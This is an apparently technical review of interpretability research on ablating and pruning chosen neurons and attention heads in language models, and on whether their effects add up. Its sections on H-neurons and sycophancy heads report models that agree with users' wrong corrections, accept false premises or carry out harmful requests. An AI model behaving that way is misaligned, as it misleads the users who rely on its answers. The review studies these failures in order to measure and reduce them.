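Pruning and fine-tuning did about equally well on GPT-2 Large. For the same increase in perplexity, pruning removed a larger share of the toxic outputs, but fine-tuning reduced the average toxicity score by more. The unedited Llama model had little toxicity to remove, with 15 toxic texts in 1,000 samples (1.5%), so the Llama result is less clear than it looks.

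Hatefi and colleagues needed to remove far fewer neurons to change the behavior of OPT-125M, a small model. They chose neurons by contrasting relevance on unwanted text with relevance on ordinary text, using 128 samples of web text as the reference set. For toxicity, the target set was 93 prompts to which the model had given highly toxic replies. Removing 100 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the edited layers, lowered average toxicity without raising perplexity, though the effect varied widely between prompts.

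The second behaviour they corrected was repetition, as when the model continues "Stop, stop, stop" with more of the same. They measured it by dividing the number of different tokens in a reply by the total. Using 53 prompts that caused repetition, they found that removing 20 neurons made replies noticeably more varied. Removing about 7,000 individual weights, 0.03% of the total, also worked, and they recommend pruning weights to reduce repetition.

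The toxicity result needs some caution because the prompt-by-prompt comparison uses the same 93 prompts that determined which neurons to prune. The original replies also all scored at least 0.9 out of 1, so almost any change to the model could lower the average. Pruning groups of the same size chosen by gradients or by Wanda, a score that multiplies weight size by input activity, reduced toxicity less. This suggests that the choice of neurons mattered, but fresh prompts and a random group would make a better test.

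The target sets may also be too small for this score. When Hatefi and colleagues used LRP to compress a larger model, the results were unstable with few samples and kept improving up to 8,192 samples. That experiment had a different purpose, but its results are a reason to recompute the scores on a second set of prompts before trusting a list of 20 neurons.

Perplexity is a weak test of how much these edits damage a model. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which pruning guided by attribution scores destroyed a model's accuracy on reasoning problems but barely changed its perplexity. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict without reasoning, so averaging over all tokens can hide this kind of damage. Pochinkov and Schoots also tested the pruned Llama model on MMLU, the general knowledge test, where accuracy fell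 from 33.6% to 33.0%. MMLU accuracy is more informative than perplexity, although guessing alone would score 25%.

### Scores that ignore direction

The clearest case of an edit that can go either way comes from Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*. They looked for neurons that respond to demographic attributes, using pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "The Christian was applying for the job" and "The Muslim was applying for the job". A neuron's score is

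BiasScore = the average over all pairs of |ā₁ − ā₂|,

where ā₁ and ā₂ are the neuron's mean activations on the two prompts. The absolute value discards the direction of the difference. A neuron that strengthens a stereotype and one that counteracts it can get the same score.

Martra and colleagues zeroed between 1 and 40 of the highest-scoring neurons and measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. The text contains the answer to some questions but not to the ambiguous ones, for which the right choice is "unknown". The bias score is positive when the model's errors lean towards the stereotype and negative when they lean against it. The table shows the scores for questions about religion, in per cent.

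| Model | Neurons zeroed | Ambiguous questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 5.33 | 3.74 |
| | 1 | 5.00 | 4.76 |
| | 5 | 3.67 | 4.63 |
| | 40 | 6.67 | 6.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 6.00 | 3.84 |
| | 5 | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| | 20 | 1.50 | −1.67 |

In the 1B model, zeroing five neurons reduced bias on the ambiguous questions but raised it on the others, and zeroing 40 raised both. In the 3B model, zeroing five neurons slightly increased bias, while zeroing 20 sharply reduced it on the ambiguous questions and reversed it on the others. The swings were even larger in Salamandra-2B, a model trained heavily on Spanish. On Spanish religion questions whose text gives the answer, its score started at −6.94, fell to −11.57 with five neurons zeroed and rose to −0.46 with 40.

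Such reversals can occur without any interaction between neurons. Suppose the effects of four neurons are additive, and zeroing each one alone changes the bias score by −2, −1, +2 and +3 points. Zeroing the first two lowers bias by 3 points, while zeroing all four raises it by 2. An editor who knew the signed effects could have predicted both results by adding them, so the reversal in this example is due entirely to the attribution score.

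In *Fairness Pruning*, zeroing only the top-ranked religion neuron in the 1B model changed the overall BBQ bias scores by about 0.1 points. Martra and colleagues infer that the rest of the network compensated, but the neuron may have little effect on the answers, since its score measures how its activation changes and not what later layers do with it. To show compensation, they would need to identify the neurons that compensated.

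Some of the smaller shifts may also be noise. BBQ has only 600 ambiguous questions about religion, and the bias score for these is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of opposite ones. Even the drop from 6.00 to 1.50 means that the difference between the two counts fell by 27, which would happen if about 14 answers switched from stereotyped to opposite. The study does not compare its results with edits to random groups of neurons.

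The edits had little effect on general test scores. Across four edits of the 1B model and five general tests, the edited model kept between 97.9% and 101.3% of its original score, with a mean of 99.5%. These edits zeroed 5 or 20 neurons, so the figures don't cover the 40-neuron edit. The percentages also understate losses when the original score is close to chance. The lowest figure, 97.9%, was a drop of 0.77 points from 37.2% on a science test where guessing gives 25%, so the model lost about 6% of its margin over guessing.

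Martra and colleagues propose a signed score, computed from pairs of prompts in which one is known to produce the biased response. This would help, but a neuron that is more active on the biased prompt may still push the answer away from the stereotype. A score based on the neuron's effect on the output avoids this problem. Martra and colleagues describe work by Voria and colleagues, who applied Dai and colleagues' method to stereotypes in BERT, measuring each neuron's effect on the stereotyped answer. They found one to three neurons per stereotype, and zeroing these neurons consistently made BERT less confident in that answer.

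*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* reports that importance for reasoning could not be localised to groups of fewer than about 100 neurons, because individual neurons had opposite effects that cancelled out.

### Hallucination, sycophancy and private data

Another way to choose neurons is to find those that predict when a behaviour occurs. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for hallucinations (plausible but false statements). They asked models each trivia question ten times, then kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured the size of each neuron's output, relative to that of its whole layer, while the model was producing the answer. They then trained a linear classifier with a Lasso penalty on these measurements to tell false answers from true ones. The neurons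 with positive weights are the "H-neurons".

These neurons made up less than 0.1% of the total in each of six models. On new trivia questions, the classifiers recognised false answers with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. Gao and colleagues chose the penalty strength, which determines the size of the group, using the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's own accuracy on trivia with the group suppressed.

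They then multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more compliant, meaning more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give in to a user's wrong correction or carry out harmful requests. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of scaling, zeroing the neurons lowers compliance by only two or three points. In Gemma 3 4B, however, sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, first rose as the factor increased and then fell.

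These experiments measured compliance, and the effect on hallucination appears weaker. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) describes a similar test on three models, with 200 new questions in each subject area. Zeroing the H-neurons raised the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.316). The paper concludes that the neurons are useful for detecting hallucinations but too few to control them, probably because many other neurons serve the same function.

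The way the classifier selects neurons makes this outcome likely. If ten neurons carry the same signal, one is enough for a good prediction, and the penalty discourages the classifier from including the other nine. This helps with detection, but zeroing only the selected neuron leaves the others in place. Neurons that respond to a coming error without causing it would give the same null result.

A third study, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that H-neurons do have some effect. It retested them in two 4B models with 500 examples and five random seeds, and found that intervening on them had a larger effect than intervening on random neurons from the same layers. But its other tests, such as repeating the selection on resampled data, indicated that other neurons could fill the same role. All three studies' results are compatible if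 the selected neurons are a small sample from a much larger set.

Studies of sycophancy also disagree about how concentrated the behaviour is. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, allow a linear classifier to recognise sycophantic answers accurately. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) instead reports that the activity involved in independent judgement weakens broadly, and reduces sycophancy by intervening on whole groups of components. Both can be right, since many components may produce a signal that a classifier can easily detect in a few heads. A classifier's accuracy on one head is therefore weak evidence of how many heads an edit has to change.

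*Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025) scores neurons by applying the same kind of integrated gradients as Dai and colleagues to the probability that the model outputs a private detail. It separates neurons that matter across languages from those that matter in only one, then zeroes both groups.

*Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) starts with a model fine-tuned on private records and selects records that an attacker can recover from it but not from the original model. The reference for each record is a copy with placeholders in place of names and other details, which a public model processes. The method looks for neurons responsible for the difference between the two models' internal representations, with a control term for differences in grammar or specialist vocabulary. Matching each record with its own reference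 removes much of the variation that makes averages over unrelated texts unreliable.

### Zeroing, scaling and fine-tuning the chosen neurons

Zeroing is the simplest edit and requires only a choice of group. Scaling generalises it by multiplying each chosen activation by a factor α, where 0 zeroes the activation and 1 leaves it unchanged. Multiplying an MLP neuron's output weights by α has the same effect and makes the edit permanent.

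Scaling allows weaker edits, and their effects should be easier to predict. Let g be the gradient estimate of the damage from zeroing a neuron. The straight-line prediction for scaling it is then

change in output = (α − 1) · g,

so doubling should help as much as zeroing hurts. The knowledge neurons came close to this on average, with a loss of 29% and a gain of 31%.

For a group whose output varies smoothly, the first-order part of the change is proportional to α − 1, and the second-order part, which includes the interactions between pairs, is proportional to (α − 1)². Halving activations instead of zeroing them therefore halves the first-order part and cuts the second-order part to a quarter. For the both-needed pair, f = ab, halving both components gives a summed effect of 1 and a joint effect of 0.75, so the sum is too large by a third, compared with a factor of two under full ablation.

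A weaker edit also changes the behaviour less, and amplifying by more than a factor of 2 makes the second-order part larger again. Gao and colleagues suggest that large factors push activations outside their normal range, which could explain why compliance sometimes fell when they expected it to rise. They conclude that simply suppressing or amplifying the H-neurons doesn't give effective control.

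A random control can also reveal side effects of the edit. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) tests neurons associated with invented references by zeroing them, amplifying them and, as a control, zeroing the same number of random neurons in five trials. The model still wrote its answers in the required format in every case after the chosen neurons were zeroed, in 99% of cases after they were amplified and in 97% after random neurons were zeroed. Broken output is therefore unlikely to explain a change in the number of false citations.

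Fine-tuning only the chosen neurons is a different kind of edit, because the score determines where to make changes and training determines what they are. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) applies this to sycophancy. A classifier trained on the features of a sparse autoencoder first identifies patterns that predict sycophantic answers, and the method translates its weights into scores for individual MLP neurons. It then fine-tunes the model with a mask M that is 1 for the weights of the top-scoring neurons and 0 for all others:

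W ← W − η · M ⊙ ∇L.

Here L is the training loss, η is the step size and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so the other weights never change.

Training avoids two of the problems with zeroing. It can increase or reduce a neuron's influence, so it matters less if the score is unsigned. The loss also reflects all the changes together, including their interactions, so the method doesn't rely on the neurons' individual effects adding up. However, training requires examples of the desired behaviour and enough computing power, and the original scores no longer predict the size of the final effect.

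Success with this method is also weaker evidence that the chosen neurons caused the behaviour, because a model can learn to override what other parts of it do, as the experiments with an added neuron show. Fine-tuning a random group of the same size from the same layers would show how much the selection contributed. Zeroing and scaling the chosen group would show whether training was necessary.

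## Measuring whether the members' effects add up

Few of the edits described so far came with a check that the chosen components' effects add up. Researchers can check this with a random-group test, in which they ablate many randomly drawn groups and compare the measured outputs with those the scores predict. They can also use a chosen-group test, in which they ablate the members of one particular group individually and then all at once, and compare the joint effect with the sum of the individual effects. Scores that make accurate predictions for random groups can still be badly wrong about the group an editor picks.

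### Random groups

Shah and colleagues tested COAR's scores on random groups that they had not used to fit them. For each test example, they ablated the groups one after another, recorded the margin each time and compared it with the prediction. They summarised the agreement with the Pearson correlation:

ρ = covariance of predicted and measured margins / (standard deviation of predicted × standard deviation of measured).

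The correlation equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when the two quantities have no linear relationship. The table gives the average over test examples. The last column is the square of the correlation, which is roughly the share of the variance in the measured margins that the predictions explain.

| Network | Share ablated | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
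| ResNet-18 | 10% | 0.74 | 55% |
| ResNet-18 | 12.5% | 0.70 | 49% |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 0.68 | 46% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 0.65 | 42% |
| GPT-2 | 1% | 0.89 | 79% |
| GPT-2 | 2.5% | 0.85 | 72% |
| GPT-2 | 5% | 0.83 | 69% |

A correlation of 0.65 leaves about 58% of the variance unexplained. Part of the error comes from the scores, which the regression estimates from noisy runs. The rest comes from interactions between components, which no sum of fixed scores can represent. Interactions probably account for much of the error, because the scores lost little accuracy when Shah and colleagues fitted them to far fewer runs.

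Leave-one-out scores did much worse on the ResNet-50, with an average correlation of 0.34. This correlation is a better measure of additivity than COAR's, because leave-one-out scores are the single effects themselves and contain no estimation error apart from rounding. If random groups of 1,136 filters were additive, subtracting the members' single effects from the intact margin would always give the measured margin, and the correlation would be 1. Instead, the single effects explain only about 12% of the variance.

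COAR does better because it fits its scores to networks that are already missing filters, so the scores include some of the interactions between filters. A high correlation for COAR shows that a linear formula fits the effects of removing random sets of filters of about that size, but not that a group's joint effect equals the sum of its members' individual effects.

The correlations fall as the groups get larger, as they would if interactions between components were the cause. Going from 10% to 15% of the ResNet-18 raises the number of ablated filters from 231 to 346, but more than doubles the number of pairs among them, from about 27,000 to about 60,000. GPT-2's scores correlated best on groups smaller than those used to fit them. Its correlations may also be higher partly because the output was the margin averaged over every token of a short story, which can smooth out interactions that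 affect only a few tokens.

The correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, as in the tests on diffusion models, or on any constant added to them. Suppose that ablating three groups lowers the margin by 1, 2 and 3. Predictions of 2, 4 and 6 have a correlation of 1 with these results, and so do predictions of 11, 12 and 13. An editor who wanted to lower the margin by 3 would choose too small a group using either set of predictions. Because adding a constant doesn't change the correlation, Shah and colleagues could set the constant to zero in the rival methods' predictions without disadvantaging those methods.

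A stricter measure compares the predictions with the measured values directly:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the measured values from their mean).

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the mean. For the predictions 2, 4 and 6, the squared errors sum to 14 and the squared deviations to 2, so R² is 1 − 14/2 = −6 despite the perfect correlation.

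### Why random groups say little about a chosen one

Summed effects can predict the joint effects of random groups perfectly, including their scale, and still fail for a particular group. For example, a network might have 1,000 components, of which 990 have effects that add up exactly. The other ten back each other up, so any one of them is enough to sustain some behaviour. A random group of 50 components would contain all ten less than once in ten trillion draws, so no feasible number of random ablations would reveal the interaction, and the predictions would be exact every time. Yet ablating those ten together would remove the whole behaviour, even though their individual effects sum to zero.

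People editing a network look for components that serve the same behaviour, and these are the most likely to interact. In GPT-2 small, a random 5% of the attention heads is seven heads. The IOI task has eleven known name-copying and backup heads, and a random group of seven contains about 0.5 of them on average.

We also can't infer from large groups whether the effects in a small group add up. Groups of 1,136 filters in the ResNet-50 are far from additive, but each contains about 645,000 pairs that could interact. The eight filters in the chain-link fence edit form only 28 pairs, so their effects may well add up.

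### Eleven heads in GPT-2 small

In a chosen-group test on the IOI heads, Gong and colleagues zeroed the three name-movers, which copy names, and the eight backups, separately and in groups. The table shows how far the margin fell from its intact value of 2.57, averaged over four samples of prompts.

| Heads ablated | Summed effect | Joint effect | Joint / summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
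| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

Adding up the eleven single effects predicts that the margin will fall by about a quarter, but it actually falls by half. Gong and colleagues describe a random set of the same size as approximately additive, though they give no figures for it. A random set is an easy test of additivity, because eleven random heads include, on average, fewer than one of the heads in the table, and heads that play no part in the task have little opportunity to interact.

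The three name-movers pass the test when grouped without their backups, even though the backups compensate for them. The backups reduce the damage whether one name-mover is missing or all three are, so the single effects and the joint effect are both small, and the single effects add up to the joint one. An additive result therefore doesn't rule out compensation by components outside the group. It only means that the members' effects add up while everything else stays in place.

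Nearly all the excess damage comes from the interaction between the name-movers and the backups. If we treat each set as one unit, the interaction term is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Within each set, the joint effect is slightly below the sum of its members' individual effects.

Whether the eight backups' effects add up also seems to depend on which other heads are ablated. Gong and colleagues found that each backup had an average effect of 0.102 when the name-movers were already ablated, compared with 0.046 in the intact network. Eight effects of 0.102 sum to 0.82, but ablating all eight backups in that state lowers the margin from 1.30 to 0.28, a drop of 1.02. So the backups' joint effect is slightly less than the sum of their separate effects in the intact network, and more than the sum once the name-movers are ablated. This reversal is tentative, because the gaps between the joint effect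 and the sum are only 0.07 and 0.20, and the margin itself varied by about 0.1 between samples of prompts. The gap of 0.63 for all eleven heads is much harder to attribute to noise.

These figures are averages over many prompts, which can hide interactions. If a group's joint effect exceeded the sum of its members' effects on half the prompts and fell short by the same amount on the rest, the group would look additive overall. Comparing the joint and summed effects on each prompt would reveal this without further ablations.

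The ratio in the last column can also mislead when some members have negative effects. If two components have single effects of 1.0 and −0.9, their summed effect is 0.1. An interaction term of only 0.1 then doubles the total, and the ratio is as large as the one for the eleven heads. Reporting the difference between the joint and summed effects as well is safer.

### How the choice of output changes the answer

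Whether the members' effects seem to add up depends on which output the researcher measures. The name-mover result uses the margin between the logits of two fixed names. If the effects of two ablations on the logits add up, their effects on this margin do too. This isn't true of several other common measures.

One of them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is popular because it covers every possible next token and doesn't require a designated wrong answer. Let p be the intact network's next-token probabilities and v the change in the logits that an ablation causes. The divergence is zero when v is zero and can never be negative, so v = 0 is a minimum, where the slope is zero. For small changes, the first term that matters is therefore quadratic. Gong and colleagues derive it as

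KL ≈ ½ vᵀFv, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where vᵀFv is the variance of the logit changes when each token counts in proportion to its probability. Now suppose that a second ablation changes the logits by w, and that ablating both components changes them by exactly v + w. Then

KL(joint) ≈ KL(v) + KL(w) + vᵀFw.

The last term does not depend on any interaction inside the network. If the two changes are equal, the joint divergence is four times each single divergence, or twice their sum. If they are opposite, it is zero. If vᵀFw = 0, the joint divergence is the sum of the two single ones.

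For example, suppose two answers are equally likely and each of two ablations shifts the gap between the answers' logits by 0.2. Each ablation alone gives a divergence of 0.005. Together they give 0.020 if the shifts are in the same direction and 0 if they are in opposite directions.

Accuracy is also misleading, because it changes only when the margin crosses zero. Suppose an image has a margin of 3 and each of two ablations lowers it by 2. Neither ablation alone changes the answer, but together they make it wrong. Accuracy makes the two components look like an either-suffices pair, although their effects on the margin add up exactly.

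Even the margin can mislead if it is measured against whichever wrong answer has the highest logit, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments. Suppose two wrong answers are tied for second place, and each ablation raises a different one's logit by 1. Either ablation alone lowers the margin by 1, but so do both together, because both wrong logits rise by 1 and the margin uses only the highest.

The table collects these examples. In all of them the logit changes are exactly additive.

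| Output recorded | Change made by each ablation | Summed effect | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin over a fixed rival | Lowers the margin by 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Margin over the strongest rival | Raises a different one of two tied rivals by 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Errors on one image with margin 3 | Lowers the margin by 2 | 0 | 1 |
| KL divergence | Shifts the gap by 0.2, same direction | 0.010 | 0.020 |
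| KL divergence | Shifts the gap by 0.2, opposite directions | 0.010 | 0 |

### Sycophancy heads in Gemma 2

The choice of output matters a great deal in *Gotta Catch them all*, a study of sycophancy by Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026). They tested the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, on 948 situations in which someone pressures it to agree. A system prompt told the model to play a warm person who wants harmony, an ingratiating one who wants approval, or an anxious one who avoids conflict. They then zeroed attention heads and measured the KL divergence between the next-token distributions before and after.

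| Persona | Six heads: summed | Six heads: joint | Ratio | Ten heads: summed | Ten heads: joint | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.0322 | 0.0057 | 0.18 | 0.0723 | 0.0696 | 0.96 |
| Ingratiating | 0.0138 | 0.0023 | 0.17 | 0.0350 | 0.0519 | 1.48 |
| Conflict-avoidant | 0.0170 | 0.0041 | 0.24 | 0.0479 | 0.0606 | 1.27 |

For the top six heads, the joint effect is only about a fifth of the summed effect. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the heads compensating for each other almost entirely when all six are ablated together. But components that compensate for each other should have a joint effect larger than the sum of their separate effects, as the either-suffices pair and the eleven IOI heads do. It is also hard to see how the six heads could compensate for each other when all of them are off.

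Jain and colleagues' results for pairs of heads suggest another explanation. They ablated heads 10 and 11 in layer 22 together and got a joint divergence of 0.004, against a summed divergence of 0.019. They classify the two as backups that can substitute for each other. Since the two single effects sum to 0.019, the larger one must be at least 0.0095, which is more than twice the joint effect. Ablating the other head as well therefore undoes much of the change caused by ablating the head with the larger effect. One would expect this from two heads that push the output in opposite directions. One wouldn't expect it from backups, or from a pair in which both heads are needed, because ablating both heads of such a pair does as much damage as ablating one. The other two pairs that they call redundant follow the same pattern.

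Opposing heads can produce these numbers without interacting. By the formula above, two additive logit changes can give a joint divergence anywhere from zero to twice the summed divergence. The six pairs that Jain and colleagues report have ratios between 0.16 and 1.74, so all six are compatible with exact additivity in the logits. That includes heads 3 and 9 in layer 22, which have the ratio of 1.74 and which they describe as working in synergy. Two heads that push the logits in similar directions would give the same result without interacting. For larger groups, additive changes can give any ratio from zero to the number of heads, and the ratios for six and ten heads fall well inside that range.

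The quadratic formula holds only for small changes, and the changes here are typically small. The largest average divergence in the table, 0.07, corresponds to a typical logit change of less than 0.4. Individual situations may have produced larger changes.

The study therefore does not show whether these heads' effects add up. Jain and colleagues could check this with the ablations they have already run. For each situation, they would sum each token's logit changes from the single ablations and compare the total with that token's logit change from the joint ablation.

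### Induction heads

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) provides a chosen-group test for induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Wang used only the weights of GPT-2 small to group its heads into communities, scoring how well each later head can read what each earlier one writes. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's strongest induction heads.

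To measure copying, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by a repeat of them. A model that can copy will predict the tokens easily the second time, though they are unpredictable the first time. The induction gain is the drop in prediction loss from the first block to the second. Wang replaced the outputs of different sets of heads with their averages and recorded the percentage of the gain that disappeared.

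| Model | Five induction heads | Rest of the community | Sum of the two | Whole community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 72.9% | 133.7% | 94.7% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 75.4% | 80.1% | 93.4% |

Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer destroyed only 2% to 3% of the gain, so the community matters for copying. In GPT-2 small, the effects of the two parts are less than additive, since summing them counts 39 percentage points of the loss twice. One would expect this if the induction heads depended on other heads in the community.

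However, the scale could produce this result. At a 100% loss, the gain is zero and copying has stopped. The loss can exceed 100% only if the model predicts the repeated block worse than the original, so the joint effect was very unlikely to reach 133.7% regardless of how the heads were connected. A similar limit applied to the universal heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

GPT-2 medium is more informative because the sum of its two separate effects is below the limit. Switching off the whole community destroys 13 points more than that sum. A ceiling can't explain the excess, because it would have reduced the joint effect. The pattern fits a backup mechanism, in which the rest of the community compensates for most of the loss when only the five induction heads are off.

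Wang writes that the whole community destroys far more than the sum of its parts and takes this as a sign of redundancy. But in the table's two-part split for GPT-2 small, the whole destroys less than the sum. Wang's claim may still be right for heads taken one at a time, since Wang describes the other 25 heads as having almost no effect individually, yet together they destroy 72.9% of the gain. The same 30 heads could then be more than additive as separate heads and less than additive as two blocks, so a result about additivity means little unless the researcher specifies the parts.

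### Lucky scores

A group can also fail the test because its members' scores were too high. Suppose that 1,000 components have no effect, and that each score is pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. The ten highest scores will still average about 2.65, because they are the highest of 1,000. Their sum is about 26.5, while the true joint effect is 0. Someone who compared the two numbers might wrongly conclude that the components interact strongly.

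Real scores are a mixture of signal and luck. If the true effects vary between components with variance τ² and the noise has variance σ², and both follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the expected true effect of a component with score s is

s · τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If the true effects and the scoring errors have equal variances, the true effects of the top-ranked components average half their scores. The top ten of 1,000 components would have scores summing to about 37 and true effects summing to about 19. Even if those effects added up perfectly, the group's joint effect would be only about half the sum of its scores.

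This error makes groups look less than additive when the editor selects the highest scores, so it can't explain the excess damage from the eleven IOI heads. Those heads also came from earlier work on the circuit, not from a ranking on the prompts Gong and colleagues used for the comparison.

Adding more examples reduces the problem slowly. Four times as many examples halve the noise, which would still leave the ten useless components with a total score of about 13. It is better to measure the single effects and the joint effect again on examples not used to choose the group. Both measurements should use the same new examples, so that any peculiarity of those examples affects both sides of the comparison.

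## Why the effects of members do not always add up

Ablating the eleven IOI heads together did almost twice as much damage as the sum of their single effects. An exact formula for the joint effect adds to that sum a term for every pair, trio and larger subset of the group. In a transformer, these terms arise when one component reads another's output or when several feed the same nonlinear step. One consequence is self-repair, in which later components make up for part of what an ablation removes.

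### A term for every subset

The interaction term of a pair is whatever remains of the joint effect after subtracting the single effects. The same step works for three components:

I(A, B, C) = D(A, B, C) − [D(A) + D(B) + D(C)] − [I(A, B) + I(A, C) + I(B, C)].

Continuing in this way gives, for any group S,

D(S) = single effects + pairwise terms + third-order terms + … + I(S).

The equation always holds, because each term is by definition what the smaller ones leave over. Substituting the definitions into one another expresses any term through measured damage alone:

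I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) · D(R), summed over all subsets R of T.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example from the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating MLP 1 lowers the score for later years by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, and ablating both lowers it by 1.107. The interaction term is therefore 0.216, about a fifth of the joint effect.

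A group of n components has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty subsets, of which n are single components. Each of the other subsets has an interaction term, so there are 26 terms for five components and 1,048,555 for twenty. Measuring them all would take one ablation per subset. Measuring only the pairs is feasible, since twenty components have 190, but correcting only for pairs can make the prediction worse. Suppose a behaviour needs all five members of a group, so that ablating one or more of them does a total damage of 1. The single effects sum to 5, while the true joint effect is 1. Each of the ten pairs has a term of −1, which brings the prediction to −5, further from the true effect. The trios then add 10, the sets of four subtract 5, and the full set adds 1, which brings the prediction to the correct value of 1.

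Sometimes only the total of many terms matters. Gong and colleagues prove that turning off a set S changes another component's effect by the sum of all the terms linking that component to S. For a backup head and the three name movers, three ablations (the backup alone, the name movers together, and all four heads) are enough to calculate the sum of the seven terms.

### The second-order approximation

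To see what makes a pairwise term large, give each component a dial tᵢ that runs from 0 (intact) to 1 (ablated). In between, the component's output is a mixture of its current value and the inserted one. Near the intact network, the output is approximately

f(t) ≈ f(0) + Σᵢ fᵢtᵢ + ½ Σᵢ fᵢᵢtᵢ² + Σ fᵢⱼtᵢtⱼ,

where the last sum covers each pair once. Here fᵢ is the slope for dial i, and fᵢⱼ is the rate at which turning dial j changes that slope. The second derivatives together form the Hessian matrix. Turning only dial i to 1 gives the single effect, −fᵢ − ½fᵢᵢ. Turning dials i and j to 1 gives both single effects plus −fᵢⱼ. The diagonal of the Hessian thus belongs to the single effects, and its cross terms are the departure from additivity:

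I(i, j) ≈ −fᵢⱼ.

For ablations that are not small, the exact version averages this derivative over all settings of the two dials:

I(A, B) = −∫₀¹∫₀¹ (∂²f/∂s∂t) ds dt.

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* derives an integral of this kind for components in two different layers.

Editing components only partially shrinks the cross terms faster than the single effects, so weak edits are closer to additive. Editing more components can make the cross terms larger relative to the single effects. In a group of 100 components, each with a single effect of 1 and a pairwise term of 0.01 with every other member, the 4,950 pairs add 49.5 to a summed effect of 100. If the pairwise terms had random signs, they would mostly cancel, typically leaving a total below 1. Large groups are therefore a problem mainly when their members interact in the same direction, as components that serve one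 behaviour may well do.

### Where the terms arise in a transformer

Head outputs add exactly in the residual stream. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that the logits are a fixed linear function of the summed layer outputs, divided by one number that measures the size of the stream. If that number stayed constant and no later layer read the heads' outputs, the effects of ablating several heads would add up exactly.

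The division is called normalisation, and most transformers also apply it before each attention and MLP layer. Ablating a head often shrinks the stream, so dividing by its size enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for a head whose output passes only through the final normalisation:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect.

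S and S′ are the size of the stream before and after the ablation, and the direct effect is the amount that the head's own output adds to the logit. Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so normalisation offsets more than a third of the head's contribution. If ablating a second, similar head as well raises the ratio to 1.04, the logit drops by 0.64 in total, close to the 0.62 obtained by adding the two heads' separate effects. Normalisation can therefore make the effect of ablating each head misleadingly small even when the effects nearly add up.

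MLP neurons can cause much larger departures from additivity. Suppose two heads each add 1 to the input x of a neuron that outputs x − 1 when x is above 1, and 0 otherwise. The neuron outputs 1 with both heads present and 0 if either is removed, so the heads are a both-needed pair. If the neuron instead output x up to a maximum of 1, either head alone would produce the full output, and the heads would be an either-suffices pair. When two components push a neuron's input in the same direction, an upward-curving response makes their effects less than additive, and a downward-curving response makes them more than additive.

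Attention makes the effects of earlier components interact, because a head multiplies the information at each token by an attention weight. If one component determines where the head attends and another supplies the information there, the head passes on that information only when both are present.

Components in series interact even if every step is linear. Let component A add an amount a to the margin, and let a later component B read A's output and add w·a. Ablating A removes (1 + w)a, because B then has nothing to read. Ablating B removes wa. Ablating both removes (1 + w)a, so

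I(A, B) = −wa.

The combined effect of A and B is smaller than the sum of their separate effects if w is positive, because B passes on A's contribution, and larger if w is negative, because B cancels part of that contribution. A nearly linear network downstream therefore guarantees near-additivity only for components that don't feed each other.

The theory does not yet give useful limits on interactions between components several layers apart. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* derives a bound on how strongly one attention head can respond to a change at a single token, and the bound held at all twelve places tested in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Combining such bounds across many layers has not been verified and would probably give a very loose limit. The paper also reports nonzero measured interactions in that model on three of five IOI sentences.

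### What patching one component measures

Interactions also affect the scores of single components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show this by comparing two standard ways of patching a component, both of which use a clean prompt and a corrupted one. Noising runs the clean prompt and inserts the component's value from the corrupted prompt, so the resulting drop is a leave-one-out score. Denoising runs the corrupted prompt and restores the component's clean value. Write Y(x, m) for the output when the network runs on prompt x and the component has its value from prompt m. The two measurements are then

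removal effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted),

restoration effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted).

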